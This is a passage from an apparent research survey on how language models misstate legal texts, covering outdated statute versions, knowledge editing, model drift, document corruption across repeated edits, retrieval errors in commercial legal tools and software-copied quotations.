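In one of the test problems, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum from Thailand's Social Security Fund. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against the sister because the section then in force, last amended in 1999, did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them for cases with no closer relative. Given the 1999 text, a model reached the same result as the court, but given the current text of the section, it awarded the sister the money. Checking that the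 section exists, or even that the quotation matches the official website, would not have caught the mistake.

To measure this effect, the researchers gave 13 models with public weights the sections the court had relied on, once in the version in force on the decision date and once in the current version. The models answered all 1,670 problems three times in each condition, and other models graded the answers on the Thai bar's 10-point scale.

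| What happened to the cited law | Problems | Points lost by reading the current text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended, wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amended, rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

Across all 759 problems with amended law, the average loss was 0.25 points. The loss for repealed law is larger partly because the current statute book has no text for a repealed section, so the models had to answer without it. That row therefore measures the harm of missing law more than wrong law.

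The amendment that made no difference in one case replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a rule on dividing property after divorce. An amendment to the Bankruptcy Act looks just as minor, but it removed the protection for the buyer in the case, who had lost the property under section 114. The sentence protecting good-faith buyers used to refer to "the two preceding sections" and now refers only to section 115. A cross-reference was also the detail a model would most easily get wrong in the Minnesota statute on authentication.

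The researchers also measured the size of each amendment. They listed every three-character sequence in the old and new versions and calculated how far the two lists differ:

$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of sequences in both versions}}{\text{number of sequences in either version}}$$

Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with no sequence in common have a distance of 1. Changes of wording caused almost no loss of points at any size, but even small changes to the rule caused some. The average loss from a change to the rule was 0.21 points when the distance was below the median and 0.54 points when it was above.

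Reading the wrong rule lowered the models' scores by 0.45 points out of 10, mostly because they gave worse reasons for the same verdict. They reached the court's verdict in 57.6% of answers with the current text of amended law and 59.2% with the text in force at the time. They also cited nearly the same sections in both conditions, so a test that checks only section numbers would miss most of the harm. The better models in this group lost more, up to 1.35 points on repealed law, presumably because they made more use of the text they were given. The experiment did not include any of the strongest commercial models, which might lose even more or might notice that the text is too recent for the case.

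Even the date of the judgment does not always determine which version of the law applies. Some courts in the Thai collection applied law that the legislature had already repealed by the time they ruled, because the dispute predated the repeal. *LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for updating models on Chinese law, lists what a lawyer has to consider when choosing between an old statute and a new one, including the timing of the events and the severity of the penalties. A user who asks a model for "the law" without giving dates has left out information that the answer depends on.

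### Training cutoffs and outdated wording

A model's training text ends on a date called the training cutoff. Developers then spend months on further training and testing, and people may use the model for a year or more after its release. Unless the model has access to current sources, its answers can't reflect amendments passed after the cutoff.

A model may not recognize that a question is about something newer than its training cutoff. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) tested systems in which one model passes a question to another that can search the web. Asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told the second model to look up the song of that name by Lord Huron. The second model returned the song's correct release year, 2015, instead of the book's. Similarly, a lawyer who asks about a new statute with a familiar name could get an accurate account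 of an older statute of the same name.

A model can also recite outdated law when the amendment came before its training cutoff. Suppose courts and lawyers quoted a section 100 times a year for 20 years, the legislature amended it, and they quoted the new version 100 times in the year before the cutoff. The training text would contain 2,000 copies of the old wording and 100 of the new, because judgments that quote the old version stay online as records of what the court applied. Models more readily recall text that appears often, so this model would probably recite the old wording. This may explain some of the superseded text in *CLaw*'s recitations.

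A model can also give current law when the question concerns earlier law, since official websites often show only current law and a repealed statute may be hard to find online. In 69 of the 74 narcotics cases in the Thai benchmark, the court applied law that the legislature has since repealed, and narcotics was among the three areas in which models scored lowest. Adding "as of 2014" to a question helps only if the training text connected the law's wording with its dates.

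### Updating the weights

A developer could retrain a model whenever the law changes, but *EtCon* (2025) points out that further pretraining is too expensive to repeat often. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change individual facts in the weights, which they call knowledge editing. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) defines an edit as a question x_e with a desired answer y_e. If f is the model before the edit and f′ the model after it, a good edit satisfies

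$$f'(x_e) = y_e \qquad \text{and} \qquad f'(x) = f(x) \text{ for every unrelated question } x$$

Editing a model to reflect a changed statute requires a long new answer, and every character of it has to be right. Wang and colleagues note that the new answers in CounterFact, a standard test of knowledge editing, average 6.66 English characters. Articles of China's Criminal Law average 135.63 Chinese characters.

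*LeKUBE* tests whether a model can learn an amendment to a law. Law students wrote fictional amendments to China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, which no model could have learned in training. An updated model has to recite the new article, identify it from its text, identify whether a given detail has changed, and answer a question about a case whose outcome depends on the amendment. It also has to recite the unamended articles. The test compares updating one chapter with updating all of them, and checks whether the model retains an early update after later ones. Wang and colleagues tried several methods, including fine-tuning and direct editing of the weights, and found that they fell notably short of what legal work needs.

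Later studies of ordinary facts show that the result depends heavily on the editing method. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) applied edits one after another to two old, small models. With a method called ROME, the models had lost all the earlier edits by the 25th, and their answers to unrelated questions had also changed. MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers of the network, showed no such losses in the same test on the larger model.

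More recent editing methods allow more edits before the model deteriorates. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, held steady until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. Scores on BoolQ, a test of factual knowledge and reading comprehension, suffered more. For comparison with those 5,000 edits, the Thai statute book has 106,041 sections. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, fine-tuned a model on new facts and then combined its weights with those of the original. This worked better over successive updates than earlier editing methods and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

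An edit that works in a test can also fail in use. *EtCon* describes edited models that have stored a new fact but don't apply it when they write a longer answer. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that training an edited model for another purpose usually weakens the edits, though in a few cases they survived or improved slightly. A developer who corrected 500 sections in January would have to test them all again after any further training in June.

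Knowledge editing is also unsuited to keeping legal records because it replaces an old answer with a new one. A court deciding the sister's claim still needed the 1999 text after 2015. To serve as a record of the law, a model would have to keep every version and connect each one with its dates, which a database does by adding a row for each new version.

### When the model changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked the models to think step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, with answers averaging 638 characters, but in June it mostly wrote only "No", and the average fell to four.

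The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence about GPT-4's knowledge of mathematics than it seems. Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version answered "not prime" for 99.7% of all the numbers, so it was bound to score about 50%. Its response to the instruction had changed. GPT-4 improved between March and June on questions that required combining several facts. For someone who depends on a particular answer, though, the lack of warning matters more than the reason for a change. The researchers noted that outsiders could not tell when or how OpenAI updated its models.

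The study also counted how often the two versions gave different final answers. On a second mathematical task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed. Accuracy alone can hide such changes. If a model recites 80 of 100 sections correctly in both March and June, its accuracy is the same, but as many as 40 sections could have switched between right and wrong.

These models are now of historical interest, and other studies from the time found less drift. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to the same questions every month and, for some, every day. Chen, Zaharia and Zou report that most of the shifts it found on common benchmarks were below 5%. Newer releases can still get worse at a particular task. For example, GPT-5.1 invented more case citations than a 2024 version of GPT-4o in the drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues.

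The software around a model can change too. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 difficult tasks in two releases of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents: the current one and one a year older. The model passed almost the same number of tasks with each. But the outcome for the same task differed in 12 of 135 comparisons between the two releases, and in 6 of 135 comparisons between repeated identical runs.

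### Different answers to the same request

Those six differences arose with the same model, software and tasks. Such differences usually come from random sampling. Outputs often vary even when the model always takes the most probable token, which should make the output identical every time.

The remaining variation arises largely because providers save money by processing many users' requests together in batches, and a batch's size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. The order can affect the result because computers round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

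Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are tiny and the same token usually still ranks first. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may change too. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people send requests at the same moment. Providers can prevent this by always adding the numbers in the same order, but that makes the model slower.

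Average scores vary much less than individual answers. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran their models three times with a search tool, each model's overall score varied by at most 0.09 points on a 10-point scale. That stability makes the ranking trustworthy, but it doesn't help a lawyer who needs one section and relies on a single answer.

If a model's output isn't repeatable, nobody can check later what it produced, and the problem gets worse when the provider retires the model. Minnesota still publishes the 2013 edition of its section on authentication, although a newer edition has replaced it. A commercial model, by contrast, normally becomes unavailable some time after its successor is released. A court that wants to know why a lawyer received a certain answer in 2024 then can't run the same request again. Users of models with public weights can keep a copy of the weights and the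 software. Everyone else has to save the prompt, the output, the date and the exact name of the model when they use it.

### Copying a document through a model

So far the model has worked from memory, but people also give models documents to edit and expect everything they didn't ask to change to stay the same. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested whether it does, using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 kinds of work, from accounting to music notation.

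Edited documents are hard to check automatically because there are many good ways to carry out an instruction, so each test uses edits that can be undone. In one example, the model splits a nonprofit organization's ledger into a separate file for each expense category. In a new session, it merges those files back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so the test doesn't need a separate answer key. Each such pair of edits is a round trip, and each test chains ten round trips, for a total of 20 edits. The documents have about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that it doesn't need.

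A separate program for each kind of document scores how much of the content has survived. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40%, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing the 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not. The table shows the average scores of five of the 19 models, out of 100.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
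|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the best three models lost about 25% of the content, and the full set of 19 lost about 50%. Losses slow down somewhat as the edits go on, but they do not stop. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing content at the rate of its first round trip, it would have scored 56 after ten round trips (100 × 0.943^10) instead of 71.5. After 100 edits, its score was below 60.

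Individual documents mostly fared well until a sudden large loss, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. Drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip accounted for about 80% of the total loss, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had such a drop in 38% of its runs. A person who checks the first few edits and finds no errors therefore learns little about the next one. Weaker models mostly leave content out, while the best ones mostly keep it but get it wrong, which is harder to spot because the document is still the right length.

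Longer documents lost more of their content. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Losses also varied with the kind of document. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code without loss, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

These scores measure meaning rather than exact wording, so they may be too high for a statute. In other ways the test is harder than ordinary work. Few people reorganize a whole document 20 times without looking at it, and correcting a date in a contract is much easier than splitting a ledger and merging it again.

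Laban and colleagues expected that tools might help, since a model that can run a program doesn't have to write out the whole document. They gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the programmer Simon Willison objected that a model writing a file with such a tool still rewrites the whole document. Good coding agents have a command that replaces one piece of text and leaves the rest unchanged. The objection is strong, but the models could have written code to make such replacements, and GPT-5.4 often edited with code.

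The researchers largely accept such limits, and say in the paper that their agent was basic. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which they posted in May 2026, calls the benchmark a stress test and adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialized tools. The models have also improved. In the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the score rose from 14.7 to 71.5. The published results don't include the best models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

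Repeatedly rewording a text with a model is riskier than editing it, because the model rewrites every sentence. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that longer chains of machine translation distorted texts more. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times in a row. The notes kept the general picture of the patient and remained just as useful for predicting whether the patient would return to the hospital. But they gradually lost the details that separate one diagnosis from another, which made them steadily less useful for assigning diagnosis codes.

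Models can also fail at plain copying. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) found that models often make mistakes when copying a long passage in the prompt. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), several models could copy a list of 100 numbers into a program almost perfectly, but none ever managed 300. The test included old models with public weights, so the exact limits are probably out of date.

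### Changing only the selected lines

The obvious remedy is to have the model decide what to change and ordinary software make the change. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) compared this with having the model rewrite the whole file, using 83 corrections to configuration files, which hold a program's settings. When Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the whole file, 97.6% of the results were correct. A weaker model got only 2.4% right because it reformatted nearly every file it touched. When the model only named the setting and its new value, and a program made the edit, the result was correct every time with both models. A strong model can therefore rewrite a short file quite reliably, but one bad file in 40 is still a high error rate for a task that software can do perfectly.

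Prose has no named settings, so the model has to mark the place to edit in another way, such as by quoting the text to replace. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested this format with 97 correct edits that a program had derived from known answers. Eleven went wrong because the quoted text occurred more than once and the software changed the first match. Statutes often repeat phrases such as "subject to subsection (2)", so a careful system would refuse to act on an ambiguous match. Line numbers avoid the ambiguity, and every edit that used them in the same test succeeded. But a model has to get the numbers right, and *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) warns that models are bad at this.

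The document may also change after the model reads it and before the software saves the edit. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ties each edit to one version of the file and saves only the exact result that the system has previewed. In a test with deliberately introduced faults, it saved no faulty edits, while each of the ordinary patching methods saved more than 100. The system controls where an edit goes and what else it changes, but it does not check whether the new text is true.

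Editing only the selected lines can also change too little. In *EditPropBench* (2026), one fact in a scientific manuscript changes, and the model has to update every statement that depends on it. The best system missed about 30% of the harder statements, which refer to the fact indirectly. A legislature that repeals a section likewise has to update every cross-reference to it. Software that compares two versions of a file shows every character that changed, but not the sentences that should have changed and didn't.

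## What retrieval fixes and what it leaves wrong

Retrieval removes the main cause of closed-book errors because software finds the record and places it in the prompt, so the model no longer has to reproduce it from its weights. Whoever runs the collection can add an amendment on the day it takes effect, keep the old version beside it, and show readers where each passage came from. In the Japanese bar exam test, Choi and colleagues found that all three models hallucinated less when the prompt included the relevant statutes. But in ordinary use the software has to find the right statutes first, and the model still writes its answer one token at a time.

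### Where errors enter

Before anyone asks a question, retrieval software divides the collection into passages short enough to fit in a prompt and indexes them. For its retrieval experiment, *GPBam* split German statutes at paragraph breaks and labeled each passage with the name of the law and the section. Without that label, a paragraph beginning "This does not apply if" could belong to any statute.

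If a document is missing from the collection, no later step can recover it. State law makes up 38.7% of the provisions cited in the German exam solutions, so an index of federal law alone could supply at most 54.2% of what the solutions cite. Adding Bavarian law raised that limit to 91.3%. An index of current law also lacks repealed sections. A collection can also contain a document that doesn't belong there. UNC Law Library recounts that the invented *Varghese* opinion was in Westlaw and Lexis for a few days, during which a search could have returned it.

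The software has to turn each question into a query. The user's words often work badly because statutes use different ones. Doctrinal terms of the kind that German exam cases raise appear in 38.5% of court decisions but only 0.39% of statute passages. In *GPBam*, a model first rewrote each case as three to five legal concepts or questions, which tripled the share of relevant provisions among the top 50 results.

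A query can also address the wrong issue. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked a commercial research tool whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful-death suit after a plane crash. The answer depends on the law of negligence, but the tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

The software then ranks the passages. A keyword ranking favors passages that contain the query's words, especially rare ones. The other common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *GPBam* used both and combined them with a standard formula:

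$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{r} \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}_r(d)}$$

Here rank_r(d) is the position of passage d in ranking r. A passage that comes second in both rankings scores 0.0323, higher than the 0.0307 for a passage that comes first in one and tenth in the other.

Neither method checks whether a rule is in force or applies in the user's state. Passages with similar wording can also differ in meaning. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When they asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real order in a case brought by a man called William Luther.

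Finally, the software puts the top passages in the prompt, which has limited space. The average German exam solution cites 52 provisions, so ten passages can cover at most about 19% of them. More passages cover more law but also add more irrelevant text. When *GPBam* padded the right provisions with irrelevant ones, some models lost much of the benefit and others lost almost none.

### When the weights and the supplied text disagree

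Even with the right passage in the prompt, the model may not follow it. The probability of each token depends on both the prompt and the weights, and an ordinary system doesn't guarantee that the prompt will override the weights. The weights are especially likely to override the prompt in a situation Magesh and colleagues describe, where a special rule governs the user's problem but the training text contained far more about the general rule.

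Researchers asked Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. It answered as if the standard were still law, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. All three articles that the tool cited discussed the reversal, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. The model's weights are a plausible source of the error, because decades of legal writing had treated the standard as valid, but the model may also have misread the articles. Outsiders could see which documents the tool had retrieved, but not which passages the model received.

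To tell these explanations apart, a tester would have to supply a text that contradicts what the model has memorized, for example by changing a deadline from 30 days to 45, and check which number appears in the answer. The Thai experiment on outdated law is fairly close to this test. The stronger models lost the most points when they received the wrong version, which suggests that capable models usually follow the supplied text whether or not it is correct. But most of the models in that experiment had memorized little Thai law, so often nothing in their weights conflicted with the text.

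Users of authoritative records should want a model to follow the retrieved text in its prompt. But when it does, a mistake in the collection or the ranking can pass straight into the answer, with a real source attached.

### Commercial legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024, the large legal publishers marketed retrieval as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested this and similar claims on three products and compared the results with GPT-4 answering without retrieval.

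They wrote or collected 202 questions and preregistered them, filing the questions and their plan publicly before running the test. This prevented them from choosing questions they knew the tools would fail. Eighty questions were general legal research, including bar exam questions, and 70 depended on a jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption.

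The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no source for its main points. For example, a correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and incomplete if it cites nothing. People graded every answer by hand. On a sample of 48 answers, another grader, working independently, agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time.

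| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4. But the 17% rate for Ask Practical Law AI makes it look more reliable than it was, because it often gave no usable answer. Excluding incomplete answers, 46% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

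LexisNexis's claim was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, but didn't mention that the court struck down the law in that case. Westlaw's tool took a defendant's promise about players' property in the game *Second Life*, which a court had only described, and attributed it to the court.

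Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. (A hallucination could have several causes.) Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, whose tool often had relevant documents but misread them. These figures are partly guesswork, since the researchers had to infer the causes from the outside.

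Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, this apparent safeguard may have made errors harder to find, because it removed the citation but left the overruled rule in the text.

The researchers chose hard questions and did not try to match what lawyers ask on an average day, so 17% to 33% is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use. They also ran the tests between March and May 2024, when Westlaw's tool appeared to use GPT-4, and LexisNexis released a second version of its product soon afterwards. The rates refute the marketing of the time, but they are weak evidence about the products the same companies sell in late 2026.

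### Newer evidence on legal retrieval

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, studied systems that researchers had built. They combined two search methods with four models and asked 317 questions about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and a civil code in French. They split each answer into claims and checked whether the evidence supported each one. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the law.

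GPT-5 with keyword search, the best system overall, made about 18 claims in each answer on the GDPR. Only 1.5% of those claims lacked support, but 20% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. That is close to the 24% expected if errors were independent.

Switching only the search method, from keywords to embeddings, raised the share of GPT-5's answers with an unsupported claim from 20% to 36% on the GDPR and from 8% to 22% on the civil code. Most of the extra claims on the GDPR seem to have lacked support in the evidence rather than contradicted it. Some may have been true statements from the model's weights, which this scoring method counts as hallucinations.

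The exact rates warrant some caution. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the ordinary measure gives 8.3%, while a stricter measure, meant to count only contradicted claims, gives 16.6%. The stricter measure should give the lower rate, so the two must also differ in some other way. The study also did not test any model newer than GPT-5 or any commercial legal product.

There is less evidence from users of the commercial tools, but it suggests the same kind of error. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. For example, an answer to a question about temporary insanity in Missouri cited a real case for something the case did not contain. According to Demir, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal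 propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Neither report gives an error rate, but both concern products that could look up the source.

### What search added on Thai law

The Thai benchmark NitiBench+, by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, gives the best view of current models because it tested the same 33 models in three settings. In the first, the models answered from memory. In the second, they could use a search tool that returned ten sections at a time, with no limit on the number of searches. In the third, the prompt included the sections that the court had relied on. The table shows scores out of 10 for seven of the models.

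| Model | From memory | With search | Court's sections supplied | Searches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.17 | 7.54 | 7.63 | 7.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 | 17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 7.4 |
| Pathumma | 1.71 | 1.46 | 2.70 | 2.8 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.92 | 0.0 |

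Search raised the scores of 27 models by 0.21 to 2.60 points and lowered the scores of six by 0.08 to 0.31. Claude Fable 5.1 gained only 0.38 because its score from memory was already high, above that of any model with public weights using search. The test questions are secret, but the court decisions behind them are public, so some of that score from memory may come from having those decisions in the training data.

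DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most. Its score with search matched its score with the court's own sections, so better search would apparently add nothing. It cost about 2.4 cents per problem, compared with $1.74 for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 7.55. An organization that can't afford the strongest models can therefore use search to supply much of the knowledge a cheaper model lacks, though not all of the skill in applying it.

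Four of the six models that lost points never called the search tool. A fifth, Typhoon-S, called it on about a third of the problems, and the sixth, Pathumma, searched fairly often but couldn't use what it found. A product can thus offer search and still answer from its model's weights, with no sign of this in the text. With the tool available, the 13 commercial models invented almost no sections, while OpenThai 2.0 Legal still invented 19.4% of those it cited. Users need to see whether a search took place and what it returned.

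Models with search also made many mistakes about which sections apply. The commercial models cited most of the sections the court had used (recall was 0.69 to 0.88), but also many it hadn't. Their F1 scores for citations were 0.46 to 0.66 with search, compared with 0.86 to 0.92 when the prompt included the court's sections.

The researchers built the date of the case into the search tool, so it returned only versions of the law in force on that day and the model never had to choose between versions. In a comparison on 13 models with public weights, this dated index found the court's sections 48% of the time, against 40% for an index of current law. Scores rose by 0.11 points on cases with amended law and 0.47 on cases with repealed law. These gains recovered roughly half of the points those models lost by reading current text. The sections the search failed to find probably account for much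 of the rest.

### What search added to German exam essays

The German results look much less favorable to retrieval. *GPBam* tested eight ways of supplying law to seven models with public weights, and then supplied the provisions that each reference solution cites. The table shows how the two highest-scoring models did under some of these conditions.

| Law in the prompt | Share of the cited provisions it contained | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
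|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.8 | 32.9 |
| Ten passages from ordinary search | 3.5% | 45.1 | 34.0 |
| Provisions that a model named from memory | 9.0% | 44.4 | 34.9 |
| Named provisions plus search, ten passages | 9.6% | 42.8 | 36.3 |
| The same plus provisions found through case summaries, 50 passages | 23.9% | 47.9 | 32.2 |
| The provisions in the solution | 91.3% | 47.9 | 38.3 |

The best method raised the share of relevant provisions retrieved from 3.5% to 9.6% with ten passages, and from 8.5% to 23.9% with 50. But no search method raised essay scores by more than 4.1 points out of 100, and three of the seven models did not improve significantly with any of them. Ordinary search lowered Mistral Small 3.2's score by 2.5 points.

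Supplying the solution's own provisions added between 2 and 6 points. The statutory text itself seems to have made the difference, because giving three of the models only the names of the provisions changed scores by at most 0.6 points. No model's essays cited even half of the solution's provisions, although nearly all of them were in the prompt. Even with the statute in hand, the writer of a good essay has to spot each issue and argue it through. The two strongest models in the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were not included in the retrieval experiment and might have used the text better.

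These scores are a poor measure of what retrieval does for an authoritative record. The graders assessed each essay's conclusions, application of the law to the facts and citations, but no program compared quotations with the official text. If retrieval had corrected every misquoted provision in an essay, the score might hardly have changed. An essay could also paraphrase every rule accurately without losing marks. The Thai scores have the same limitation. Both experiments therefore show how much retrieval improves legal analysis, but not how often the retrieved wording reaches the reader intact.

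### Training the law in or looking it up

*CLaw* describes a long-running dispute over whether developers should train statutes into a model or have the model look them up. One argument for training is that statutes change fairly slowly, so a model that had learned them well would stay mostly right for some time. In *CLaw*'s preliminary tests, models that searched online were poor at finding Chinese provisions, partly because search engines match surface wording and several versions of the same law circulate on the web.

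The best argument for stored knowledge is that a model needs it in order to search. In the German experiment, a model named provisions that seemed relevant, and software fetched each one by its exact number. This found 9.0% of the cited provisions, compared with 3.5% for ordinary search, even though the model doing the naming was a fairly small one. A lawyer works in much the same way, since someone who has never heard of a limitation period won't think to look one up. (The method did slightly worse than search on state law, which the model presumably knew less well.)

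Stored knowledge may also help a model detect a failed search. If it has learned that a rule has an exception and the retrieved passages don't mention one, it can search again. A model without that knowledge has no basis for rejecting a plausible but incomplete result.

Lookup is better than a model's memory for these records because a database easily keeps versions separate and can show the reader the official text. The Thai collection holds 394,943 dated texts, an average of nearly four versions of each section, and a model that replaced it would have to keep them all distinct. For patients' charts, the privacy risk of training on them is another reason to use lookup.

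On the Thai benchmark, extra legal training added little to what models remembered, but it changed how two of them searched. Z.ai's legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash did no better from memory than the original, but it scored 5.43 with search, up from 4.80, and searched 16 times per problem instead of 10. OpenThai 2.0 Legal stopped searching altogether after training on Thai legal text, while the model it came from searched about three times per problem. These examples don't rule out that better training could work, but they suggest that teaching a model to search may help more than teaching it statutes.

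*CLaw* favors combining the two, which is the better plan for exact records. The model's knowledge can suggest which section to fetch, while the wording, date and source come from the database. A wrong guess then does less harm, because the user sees the real text and number of the wrong section and has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. The fetched text can still change if the model retypes it instead of having software copy it into the answer.

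## Exact quotation and citation checking

Retrieval can put the right statute in a model's prompt, but the model can still misquote it in the answer. *When Copying Is Hard* measured how often this happens with contracts. Models had to find the requested clauses and reproduce them exactly in a structured format. Three small models succeeded 6% to 19% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the larger models tested, succeeded 56% of the time. When the models failed, they typically wrote a wrong token in the middle of a passage or stopped in the wrong place. In a similar task, one model had to quote a full laboratory procedure but stopped after the first sentence.

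Models are much better at copying a source's ID than at quoting its text. *VetScore* (2026) tested six models on veterinary questions and required them to give a source's ID and quote an excerpt from it. Only 42% of Mistral Small 4's excerpts matched the source exactly, compared with 80% for GPT-5.4 and 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though many of GPT-5.4's mismatches were only ellipses. No model gave a nonexistent ID more than about 2% of the time. This suggests having the model identify the passage by ID and using ordinary software to copy the text.

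### Letting software copy the text

Invetech's *Deterministic Quoting* describes such a system. Invetech designs medical devices, and its developers wanted quotations that staff could trust without opening the source. Their software splits documents into passages of about a paragraph and gives each one a unique reference. The model receives the passages with their references and writes an answer that includes the reference for each passage it relies on. The software discards any quotation the model writes out, looks up the reference and inserts the stored passage in a blue box. If the reference doesn't exist, the software rejects the quotation.

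Minnesota's statute on authentication, section 3E.05, shows how this could work. Someone might ask, "In March 2014, did Minnesota have to authenticate the statutes it published online?"

1. Before anyone asks, software downloads each edition from the Revisor's site. It stores the 2013 text of the section under an ID such as MN-3E.05-2013, with its heading, history line, note and link.
2. The search tool uses the date in the question to pick the 2013 edition, and puts that section and a few others in the prompt.
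3. The model writes a short answer and the ID MN-3E.05-2013.
4. The software finds that ID in its database and copies the heading, both sentences, the history line, the note and the link into a box below the answer.

The model supplied only the ID for the box, so it can't have changed "section 3E.04" to another state's cross-reference. But it wrote the answer above the box. If that answer is "Yes", it is wrong, because the note says the section takes effect on January 1, 2015. A careful reader can catch the mistake, but only because the developer stored the note with the section.

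Invetech tried its method on 60 questions with GPT-4. No quotation contained invented text, which the design guarantees. Hallucinations in the model's own prose fell from 12% to 2%, and the share of relevant quotations was about the same (90% before, 92% after). The test was small and Invetech ran it on its own private data, so it is only weak evidence that the method reduces hallucinations in the prose.

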